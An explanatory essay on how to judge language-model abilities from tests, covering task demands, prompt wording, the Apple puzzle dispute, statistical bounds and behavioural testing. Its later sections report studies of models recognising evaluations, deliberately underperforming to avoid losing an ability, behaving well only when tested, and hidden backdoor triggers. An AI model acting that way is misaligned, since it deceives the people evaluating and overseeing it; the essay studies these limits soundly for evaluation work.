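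- Give the machine people's limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat, invisible to people, can make a network call it a dog. Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, so that only changes that survived its blurring could fool them. The altered cats then looked doglike to people as well.
- Give each a version of the task that suits it. People recognise an object from a small piece of a picture until the piece shrinks below a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks declined gradually on the same pieces, but researchers had chosen those pieces by testing people. With pieces chosen by testing networks, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

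In developmental psychology, a task demand is an obstacle in a test that is unrelated to the skill being tested. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes task demands from difficulty. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into stories adds a task demand.

Researchers tested 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on a more and a less demanding version of each task. In one task, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The more demanding version asks the model to write the price of the coat. The less demanding version compares the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer, $1.50, and the tempting wrong answer, $3. For grammar, the more demanding version asks the model which of two sentences is more correct, and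 the less demanding version checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability.

Models generally scored higher on the less demanding versions, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions like the one about the coat. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points in its training, its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding versions.

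Guessing may explain part of the result for number patterns. A model without the skill can guess some answers correctly from a list but almost none when it has to write its own, so removing the list hurts weak models most. This problem does not affect the grammar result, because guessing scores 50% in both versions. Outsiders often cannot use the less demanding versions, since many companies do not release their models' probabilities.

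Testers can always vary the wording of the instructions. *State of What Art* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many rewordings of each instruction. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's performance by an average of 28% and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. On another task, a model ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. These models are small and old by today's standards, but testers can't assume that a new model is insensitive to wording without trying several versions.

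Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing the measure to suit the purpose. The average score over many wordings shows how reliable a model is, and the score on the best wording shows what a developer could get from it. To support a claim that a model can't do something, the tester should use the best wording, but should pick it on practice puzzles and then test the model on new ones, because luck inflates the best of several scores. For example, a model that guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no puzzles, with new guesses for each wording, averages 50%, but its best score over ten wordings will be about 58%.

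Making allowances can go too far, because after any failure somebody can suggest another prompt or another hour of thinking that might have helped. Firestone suggests removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the failure remains. For example, chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

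In a similar case, nine image networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all scored at or near chance. Poor visual acuity could not explain the failure, and people had the same two answers to choose from. Ducklings and pigeons can do similar tasks. People learned one such problem from six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone accepts that a more accommodating test might still reveal the ability, but few explanations are left other than that the networks lack it.

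An excuse for a model's failure should therefore include a prediction the tester can check, as in the comparison of equally long rule puzzles near the threshold and far from it.

### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, led to a public argument about such excuses. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that a program can make larger step by step.

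| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg | 2^*n* − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a row | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river | Roughly proportional to *n* |
| Blocks World | Restack *n* blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to *n* |

In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves one disk at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the other *n* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1. This gives 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* disks, or 7 for three disks.

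In River Crossing, an actor may not be with another actor's agent, on land or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs, and three people for larger ones.

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and between DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3. Each model gave 25 answers at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer and no tools. A program checked each answer by carrying out its moves one by one. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single wrong move made the answer wrong.

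On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached this collapse, they began to think for less time, although they were mostly well within their limits. Giving them an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help.

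Shojaee and colleagues also found that puzzles requiring more moves were not always harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. They suspected that River Crossing is less common in training data. They concluded that reasoning models lack problem-solving skills that generalise, and may be running into fundamental barriers.

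### The objections

The same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. The original study had included such puzzles, so even a perfect solver would have scored zero on them. This objection is correct, and running a search program on each puzzle beforehand would have revealed the problem. Lawsen also wrote that models lost points for correctly recognising these puzzles as impossible, but gave no example of a model recognising this.

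Another objection is about the length of Tower of Hanoi answers. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, and also describes a familiar argument about accumulating errors, in which a model that gets each token right with probability *p* writes *T* tokens without a mistake with probability *p*^*T*. With *p* = 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens, this is just under 37%. The next table applies both calculations to different numbers of disks.

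| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistake if *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

A list of moves for 13 disks does not fit into 64,000 tokens, so the original results for more than 12 disks were as meaningless as those for six pairs. The prompt also required models to include complete lists of moves in their thinking, so a model that wrote the list once as a draft and once as its answer would run out of tokens at 12 disks.

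But the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list takes up about 4% of the budget or less. Accumulating errors do not explain this well either. Suppose "almost perfect" at five disks means 95%, and that each move is equally likely to be right at any size. Accuracy at eight disks would then be

0.95^(255/31) ≈ 66%

which is far from a collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to make more mistakes per move when there are more disks. With 12 disks, it went wrong before the 50th move, although it got past the 100th with ten.

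Lawsen suggests that models choose to stop, an explanation that does not rely on accumulating errors. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some incomplete lists, but it does not explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues report early in the lists.

Lawsen also asked four models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports very high accuracy but gives no figures, because there were too few trials. Writing this program takes a different skill from carrying out the moves. It is also a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have memorised the solution.

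### Where the comment came from

According to the comment's acknowledgements, the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing and is not listed as an author only because the site's rules do not allow it. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that the paper was meant as obvious satire but apparently looked just like work that many people try to pass off as legitimate.

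It also contained mistakes. The first version assumed that models write out the whole list at every step, so output length grows with the square of the number of moves. That assumption put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse, and made the token budget look like the cause. After readers objected, Lawsen corrected the limit to 12 or 13 disks and blamed the assumption on a human who had commented on a draft. Even 13 is too many for a budget of 64,000 tokens. The bibliography still gives the identifier of a different paper, the one that introduced DeepSeek-R1.

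The point about River Crossing still holds, because it follows from a mathematical result that anyone can check. But someone who accepted the whole comment because of that point would also have accepted a false explanation for Tower of Hanoi.

### Apple's reply

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They write that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, which is an odd description because those puzzles have no solution. Their stronger point is that the models mostly failed from three pairs on. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so neither impossibility nor the length of the answer can explain the failure there.

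To test whether randomness caused the collapse, the researchers ran R1 at temperature zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token. R1 failed at eight disks, whereas with the normal setting it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks instead of 30, which contradicts the researchers' claim that the collapse came at roughly the same point under both settings on every puzzle. The experiment does suggest that randomness was not the cause, but it does not rule out accumulating errors, because the most probable token can be wrong.

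A score of 18.2% is impossible with 25 answers, because every score would be a multiple of 4%. The number of answers must have varied, perhaps because the researchers discarded those in the wrong format. Their description of the procedure doesn't include a count of discarded answers, so readers can't tell how much this affected the scores.

Some critics thought the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi had not helped because models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that supplying an algorithm did not help with Checker Jumping either. But that algorithm is only to try possible moves and go back when stuck. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so this result is weak evidence about whether models can carry out known steps.

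They also defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a teacher asking students to solve an integral by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students understand the method. The ban is reasonable if the claim is about what a model can do unaided, but it would be an obstacle to testing a claim about what people can achieve with the model.

### The replication and later studies

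Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. This kept every answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth legally without reaching the goal.

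These results show that the output limit was not the main obstacle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the structure of the puzzle is too complex for the model, but small errors can also accumulate over many requests. A model that needed 51 requests of five moves each and got 98% of them right would finish only 0.98⁵¹ ≈ 36% of the puzzles.

The results were very different for River Crossing, where the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two people, even with the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed to solve. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These puzzles are long but simple, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings, and nobody is ever separated from their agent.

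The hardest setting was five pairs with a boat for three, the largest solvable puzzle with that boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to the critical region in satisfiability, where solutions are rare and hard to find. They then suggest that puzzles with more than five pairs and the same boat are easier because they have more solutions, but by the rule they give earlier in the paper, those puzzles have no solutions.

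Later researchers have tried to separate finding a plan from carrying it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives models the plan and the necessary knowledge, and attributes failures on longer versions of simple tasks to mistakes in execution. Models made more mistakes when the text already contained their earlier ones. Thinking before answering reduced this effect and allowed models to complete much longer tasks. *LEAD* (2026) similarly includes the optimal strategy in its prompts for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, which makes it a better test of execution than Apple's search procedure.

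*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) is another follow-up, limited to Tower of Hanoi with at most eight disks so that neither token budgets nor impossible puzzles could affect the results. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to nine kinds of puzzle and still reports a sharp collapse in performance on Tower of Hanoi. The models in these two studies include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others from 2025, so the results don't show at what puzzle size the best models of late 2026 fail, if they fail at all.

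### Which findings survive

Apple's best-supported result is the collapse in Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. It appeared in models from several companies and persisted when the answers were short. The failure on three pairs is also valid for the models Apple tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, so the failure was not a limit of reasoning models in general. The results for six or more pairs and for more than 12 disks are not evidence about ability.

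The drop in thinking near the collapse also appeared in the replication, but its cause is uncertain. A model might write less because it predicts that it will fail, because it tends to keep answers short, or because it makes an early mistake and doesn't detect it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Sinha and colleagues treat executing a long plan as separate from reasoning, while Shojaee and colleagues at Apple count it as part of reasoning. Both agree that the models made mistakes in following steps. The Apple results support the claim that some 2025 models could not reliably write out several hundred correct moves without tools. They do not support a claim about fundamental barriers, because testing a handful of models on four puzzles can't show what other models will be able to do.

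### Models that recognise a test

A model may also do badly because it recognises the test and has a reason to fail. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

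Meinke and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems together with documents about the consequences of its score. It got 99% right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but 34% right when it read that developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored above 50%. The result shows that a model can have a skill and still score low on a test of it. It does not show that models often fail on purpose, because the researchers set up the incentive themselves.

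The possibility that a model is holding back weakens claims of inability in particular, because better prompts and more time do not help if it is. To check for this, the tester can change what the model reads about the purpose of the test and see whether the score changes, or train the model briefly on correct solutions. A score far below chance also shows that the model is using some information about the answers, since a guesser would get 20 or fewer of 100 yes-or-no puzzles right less than once in a billion tests. The model may be avoiding the correct answer on purpose, or following a misleading shortcut, as BERT did on HANS.

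### Before running the test

A tester can prevent most of the problems in the Apple dispute with a few checks before the main run.

- Run the oracle on every item. If the model has to produce a solution, confirm that one exists.
- Write out the longest correct answer and count its tokens. Leave room for a draft and for thinking, and remove sizes that don't fit.
- Include a few very easy items, such as two disks, in the same format to catch misunderstandings.
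- Count wrong answers, unusable answers and answers cut off at the limit separately, and publish all three counts. If 60 answers out of 100 are right, 15 are wrong and 25 are unusable, the score is 60% of all answers but 80% of the usable ones.
- Try several prompts and levels of reasoning effort on practice items, then use new items for the main run. If accuracy is still rising at the highest level, report the score as a minimum.
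- Decide from the claim whether the model may use tools, and state the decision with the result.

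## What a pass or a failure supports

Suppose a tester has written good rule puzzles, given the model a fair chance and marked the answers correctly. The model can pass or fail the easy puzzles, and pass or fail the hard ones. Each result supports a different conclusion.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on easy items | The model understands the question and handles simple cases | Whether it has a general method | Harder items |
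| Pass on hard items | The model handles hard cases of this kind, unless a shortcut works on them | Larger sizes, other wordings | A second generator, larger items |
| Failure on easy items | The model is unreliable at the task in this form | Whether it lacks the skill or something else gets in the way | Another prompt or answer format |
| Failure on hard items | The model does not have the skill across the whole problem space | Why it fails, and how much it can do | Easy items of the same length, more thinking time, a little training |

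The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a result is under one explanation than under another. Suppose a model with a general method would solve 99% of easy puzzles and 95% of hard ones, while a model with a shortcut would solve 95% and 50%. The general method is then only

(0.99 / 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 1.5

times as likely as the shortcut to produce ten correct answers in a row on easy puzzles, so the tester learns very little from such a run. For ten hard puzzles the ratio is (0.95 / 0.5)¹⁰, or about 613.

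Each wrong answer favours the shortcut, by a factor of 5 on an easy puzzle and 10 on a hard one. But ten wrong answers in a row on easy puzzles would be extremely unlikely for either model, so the tester should look for another cause, such as a misunderstood instruction.

These ratios compare only two explanations, but a model may also pass hard items because it has learned the quirks of one generator, as BERT did with the problems about Alice. Solving the hardest instances is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show an algorithmic skill.

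### Presence and absence of faults

Computer scientists faced the same problem long before language models. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that people can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He gave the example of a university computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would take more than 10,000 years, so any feasible test covers a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

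Small problems are an exception. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every possible input does prove that a function is correct. With three foods, there are eight possible three-term rules and therefore 2⁸ = 256 sets of rules, so a tester could try every one. With 12 foods and 51 rules, there are about 10⁹⁹ sets.

For larger problems, Dijkstra recommended looking inside the program. In *On the reliability of programs*, he explains that someone who studies a program's structure can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too. For example, a program that checks a recipe against each rule in turn treats the thousandth rule the same way as the tenth.

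This argument rarely applies to a language model. Nobody wrote the steps it uses to decide whether rules conflict, and researchers cannot yet reliably read those steps from the network. T5's success with 12 foods did not show that it would succeed with 50.

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model may solve a puzzle once and fail it the next time. One wrong answer still proves that the model is not perfectly reliable, but the tester has to repeat the puzzle to find out whether the model fails it 2% or 90% of the time.

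Testing can support the claim that a language model rarely fails. This is the claim people usually make, and they seldom claim that a model has no faults.

### What a clean run can bound

If a model fails a share *p* of the items in some population, the chance of seeing no failure among *n* independent random items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

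*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Items without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were above 1%, a model would pass all 300 items less than 5% of the time. A single failure among the 300 raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. By the same relation, a tester needs about 3/*ε* random items to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate *ε* (Srivastava, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*).

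By the same arithmetic, a model that fails all 25 items could still have a success rate as high as 11%. Apple's researchers planned 25 attempts for each model at each puzzle size, so a score of zero at one size did not prove that the model could never succeed at that size.

A success rate of 11% matters when someone can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer, because twenty independent attempts would produce at least one success about 90% of the time. Twenty-five failures are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

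The items also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 puzzles are 20 formulas in 15 versions each, and the model always gets all the versions of a formula right or all of them wrong. The tester then has only 20 independent results, and even if the model gets every puzzle right, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

The bound holds only for the population from which the tester drew the items. A clean run on 300 easy puzzles doesn't bound the failure rate on hard ones, and a test that draws from a mix of easy and hard puzzles can have the same problem. If one puzzle in 1,000 is hard and the model fails every hard puzzle but no others, a random sample of 300 has a 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74% chance of containing no hard puzzles. The tester will probably see no failures and correctly conclude that the failure rate for this population is below 1% (it is 0.1%). But the model will fail half the time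 on a job where half the puzzles are hard.

Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car. The test data include very little snow, but the owner lives in a snowy region and drives through it on nearly every trip. Suppose the car always fails in snow and never fails otherwise. Snow makes up a share *ε* of the test data and a share *δ* of actual driving. Srivastava compares this car with one that never fails, and proves that any method of estimating the failure rate in use from *m* random test items has a worst-case average error of at least

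(*δ*/4) × (1 − *ε*)^*m*

With the numbers from the puzzle example, this is 0.125 × 0.74, or about nine percentage points. The difficulty is that both cars usually produce identical test results.

A tester who knows which conditions might cause failures can test those conditions directly. For rule puzzles, this means calculating a separate bound on the failure rate for each combination of size, density and rule length. The plan has 48 combinations with 20 puzzles each, so even if a model solves all 20 in one combination, its failure rate there could still be as high as 14%. Lowering each bound to 1% would take 14,400 puzzles in total. A generator can produce them easily, but running a slow reasoning model on all of them may be expensive.

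### Missing ability or missing experience

A model may fail a test because it cannot learn the skill or because its training never covered this kind of item. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) separates these explanations by training the model briefly on a few challenge items, then testing it on new challenge items and on the original test set.

| Result after the extra training | Interpretation |
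|---|---|
| Good scores on both tests | The original training data lacked variety |
| No change on either test | The model has a more basic weakness |
| A lower score on the original test | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains a shortcut |

Liu and colleagues applied this to two models trained on MNLI, a natural language inference benchmark. One challenge set added "and true is true" to the second sentence of each pair, which leaves the meaning unchanged. After training on 100 of these examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of its original training data, a model called ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on the two tests. The model had probably struggled because it had never seen such phrases.

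On misspellings, by contrast, neither model improved much with training, and nor did a version of ESIM that could process individual letters. Training also helped little on a set with very long first sentences, although ESIM's gap there was only 2.5 points before training.

On a set about numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its score on the original test fell. A hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on this set. For instance, 35% of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and in 95% of those cases the correct answer was that the second sentence neither followed from nor contradicted the first.

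*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for questions about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved a model's scores on altered tables but lowered its scores on the original tests.

A closed gap is therefore weak evidence of a skill until the tester has checked the challenge set for shortcuts and tried items from another generator. A gap that stays open is also ambiguous, because the model may need more examples. Richardson and Sabharwal's models did well on hard puzzles after training on more than 100,000 of them. A trial with 300 might have suggested that the models couldn't learn the task.

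#### Does the training data contain the answer?

A tester who controls the training can also check beforehand whether the training data contain enough information to solve the test. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a test fair if the data meet this condition. They define the condition precisely by imagining a very simple learner that knows how each problem breaks down into steps and memorises what each operation does with each input. The test is fair if this learner gets everything right after seeing the training data.

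Consider statements of the form "if P then Q", where P is "true" or "false" and Q is "true", "false", "not true" or "not false". There are eight such statements, and four are enough for training:

- if true then false
- if true then not false
- if false then not true
- if false then true

The learner sees "not" applied to both truth values and "if ... then" applied to all four combinations of them, so it can work out the other four statements, such as "if true then not true". If "not true" had never appeared in training, the data would not determine what it meant, and a wrong answer would not be evidence of a weakness in the learner.

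Geiger and colleagues built a much larger fair test from sentences containing words such as "every", "some" and "not". The models trained on 500,000 pairs of sentences, with correct answers for each pair and for its parts. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, against 33% for guessing. A network designed for the task, which compared the two sentences phrase by phrase, scored 90%. The researchers blamed the architecture of the standard networks, since the data were sufficient and larger networks made the same mistakes.

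In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) agree that such data make a test fair but think requiring them is too strict. People can understand sentences with structures they have never seen, so it is reasonable to ask the same of models.

Their experiments also suggest that failure is weaker evidence of a fault in the architecture than it may appear. They trained small Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sentences in which phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects. They then tested the networks on sentences in which such phrases were subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." The networks scored 0%. Adding phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" to the training data, as both subjects and objects, raised the average to 32%, although results varied widely. Adding them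 only as subjects gave an average of 0.2%.

Moisio and colleagues think the networks needed evidence that different kinds of noun phrase can fill the same positions. In a slightly different version of the task, adding 60% more sentences of the familiar kinds made essentially no difference. So a network that fails a fair test may still learn the skill from more varied data.

#### Models trained on most of the web

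Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check directly whether a test is fair to a current model. They hardly need to for tests of logic, because the web is full of truth tables, logic textbooks and code for solvers. A model trained on most of the web has almost certainly seen what "not", "or" and "if" do, so lack of exposure to these basic operations is a poor explanation for failure on a rule puzzle.

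The opposite problem, where a model passes a test of generalisation without having to generalise, is now more common. Moisio and colleagues note that pretrained language models easily handle the sentences about pizzas in ovens, but that the same structure already appeared elsewhere in their training data.

When a task depends on private or invented information, such as one hospital's rules for shift rosters, the tester should make the test fair by putting that information in the prompt and checking that it determines the answer.

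Testers can still briefly train a model on challenge items if its weights are public, and some companies offer such training for their commercial models. There is no longer a single original test to compare with, so testers should check several other skills for damage. The method is especially useful for testing claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a hundred examples bring out the ability, anyone who can train the model can bring it out too, so its absence before training offers little protection.

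### Do the hardest cases matter in practice?

One objection to hard tests is that people rarely give models such difficult problems. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how difficult a problem has to be before models fail and how often problems that difficult occur in real data.

Each problem is a long list of one-way links between numbered points, and the model has to find a route from one point to another. The main measure of difficulty is lookahead, the number of steps a search must look ahead before it can tell which first step is right. The other is the number of possible first steps, or branches. The researchers generated problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2 to 16 branches, along with simple chains without branches.

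They also turned each network of links into a list of facts, such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and asked the models for the next step in a proof. The full collection contains 2,220 examples. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and ran a few of the problems on o3.

On the hard section of an older benchmark, NLGraph, o3-mini scored 99% and R1 96%. These problems had many points but an average lookahead below about 1.8, so they were easy despite the label. On the new problems, the reasoning models' accuracy dropped sharply at lookaheads of about 100 to 200 for routes, and at lower lookaheads when there were more branches. For proofs, it dropped at lookaheads of about 16 to 32. Accuracy on proofs then levelled off near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, which is what guessing would give.

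The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits, so those limits do not explain the drop. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 answers in which R1 had wrongly said there was no route, and in 15 of them it had overlooked a listed link. When they listed the links of a chain in the right order, every model was nearly perfect. They regard the results as evidence of limited reasoning, but difficulty finding one item in a long, shuffled list would explain them equally well. Either way, the models failed, and information in real documents is often scattered too.

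The researchers then measured lookahead in several large real networks, including one of general knowledge and one of academic citations. In two of them, about 99% of the possible questions had a lookahead below 100, so most were within the range the reasoning models could handle. The rest formed a long tail of much harder questions. For example, answering one question about asteroids from a database of Wikipedia facts would take 177 steps.

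The results for mathematical proofs are less reassuring. Rameshkumar and colleagues used the number of lines as a rough equivalent of lookahead. Half the proofs in their collection had more than about 16 lines, and a quarter had more than about 32. If the equivalence holds, a substantial share of the proofs lie in or beyond the range where accuracy collapsed. The models' accuracy at finding errors in these proofs also fell sharply as the proofs got longer.

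Neither comparison shows which questions people ask in practice. The network figures count every pair of points equally, although users may ask about nearby points much more often than distant ones. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may fail at a different point.

Even if hard cases are rare overall, they may be common for particular people. Suppose 95% of hospital rosters are easy and a model gets 99% of these right, while it gets only 60% of the hard ones right. Its average accuracy is

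0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 97%

but a hospital with unusually complicated shifts may get a correct roster only 60% of the time.

Dijkstra answered the objection more generally. In its lifetime, the multiplier would perform almost none of the multiplications it could do. Its users still needed every possible result to be right, because nobody knew in advance which multiplications would come up. He also pointed out that when a program has many parts, each must be extremely reliable. Rare failures matter in long tasks for the same reason.

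The objection does hold for a company that only wants to predict average performance. Such a company should weight each kind of problem by how often its customers encounter it.

### Claims about conduct

In a test of conduct, an item is hard if behaving well has a downside. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including some in which honesty risks embarrassment or obeying an instruction means giving up a goal. On some behaviours, such as the handling of harmful content, models scored so close to the maximum that the researchers could not tell whether the models were good or the scenarios too easy. Every family of models was weak at resisting adversarial inputs.

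Even a perfect score on hard scenarios is weaker evidence in a behavioural test than in a test of ability. A model can reliably solve new, hard puzzles only if it has some method that works on them. But a model that would behave badly elsewhere can behave well in a test if it recognises the test and knows what good behaviour looks like.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem with three assumptions:

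- The tester sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The model's behaviour can depend on clues about whether it is in a test.
- There are two possible models that behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere.

So no amount of testing in those situations alone can distinguish the two models, even if one is aligned and the other behaves well only when tested.

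The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The theorem shows that a model can get good test results and still behave badly elsewhere, but not how likely this is.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulation in which an agent had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surrounded the bridge. A safe agent failed in 0.009% of 100,000 attempts. Another agent, which took a dangerous shortcut whenever guardrails were scarce, failed in 0.008%. Outside the test, where only half the layouts had guardrails, the safe agent's failure rate was 0.024% and the other agent's was 48.4%. A tester who had removed the guardrails from a few test layouts would have caught the second agent quickly, but testers may not know which clue a model is using.

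Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to switch between two harmless responses depending on whether the prompt announced a test. It switched perfectly with the original announcements but mostly failed when they were reworded. This shows that ordinary training methods can deliberately produce such a switch, but not that one would appear in a model nobody had trained to have it.

A deliberately hidden trigger for bad behaviour could be much harder to find. Srivastava proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that bad behaviour can depend on a secret signal that no practical amount of black-box testing would reveal.

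Tests can find violations, measure how often they occur under known conditions, and check whether behaviour changes when the tester varies the wording or the apparent stakes. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that testing is useless or that well-behaved models are deceptive. The paper recommends adding evidence from inside the model, much as Dijkstra did for programs, but does not claim that current interpretability methods are good enough to provide guarantees.

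The paper also proves a limit on how far a model's behaviour can differ between testing and real use. If *I* measures how much the model's input reveals about whether it is being tested, the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most √(2*I*). By the same reasoning, if no method could correctly label more than 60% of an equal mix of test and real inputs, the difference is at most 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. A model that lies in 1% of test conversations could therefore lie in at most 21% of real ones. More realistic tests lower this limit, but current models often recognise tests, so for them it still allows large differences.

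Testers can avoid much of this problem by sampling conversations from actual use, as long as the model can't tell which ones reviewers will check. If reviewers find no violations in 300 random conversations, and would have noticed any, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate for the sampled period is 1%. In a service with a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 10,000 violations a day.
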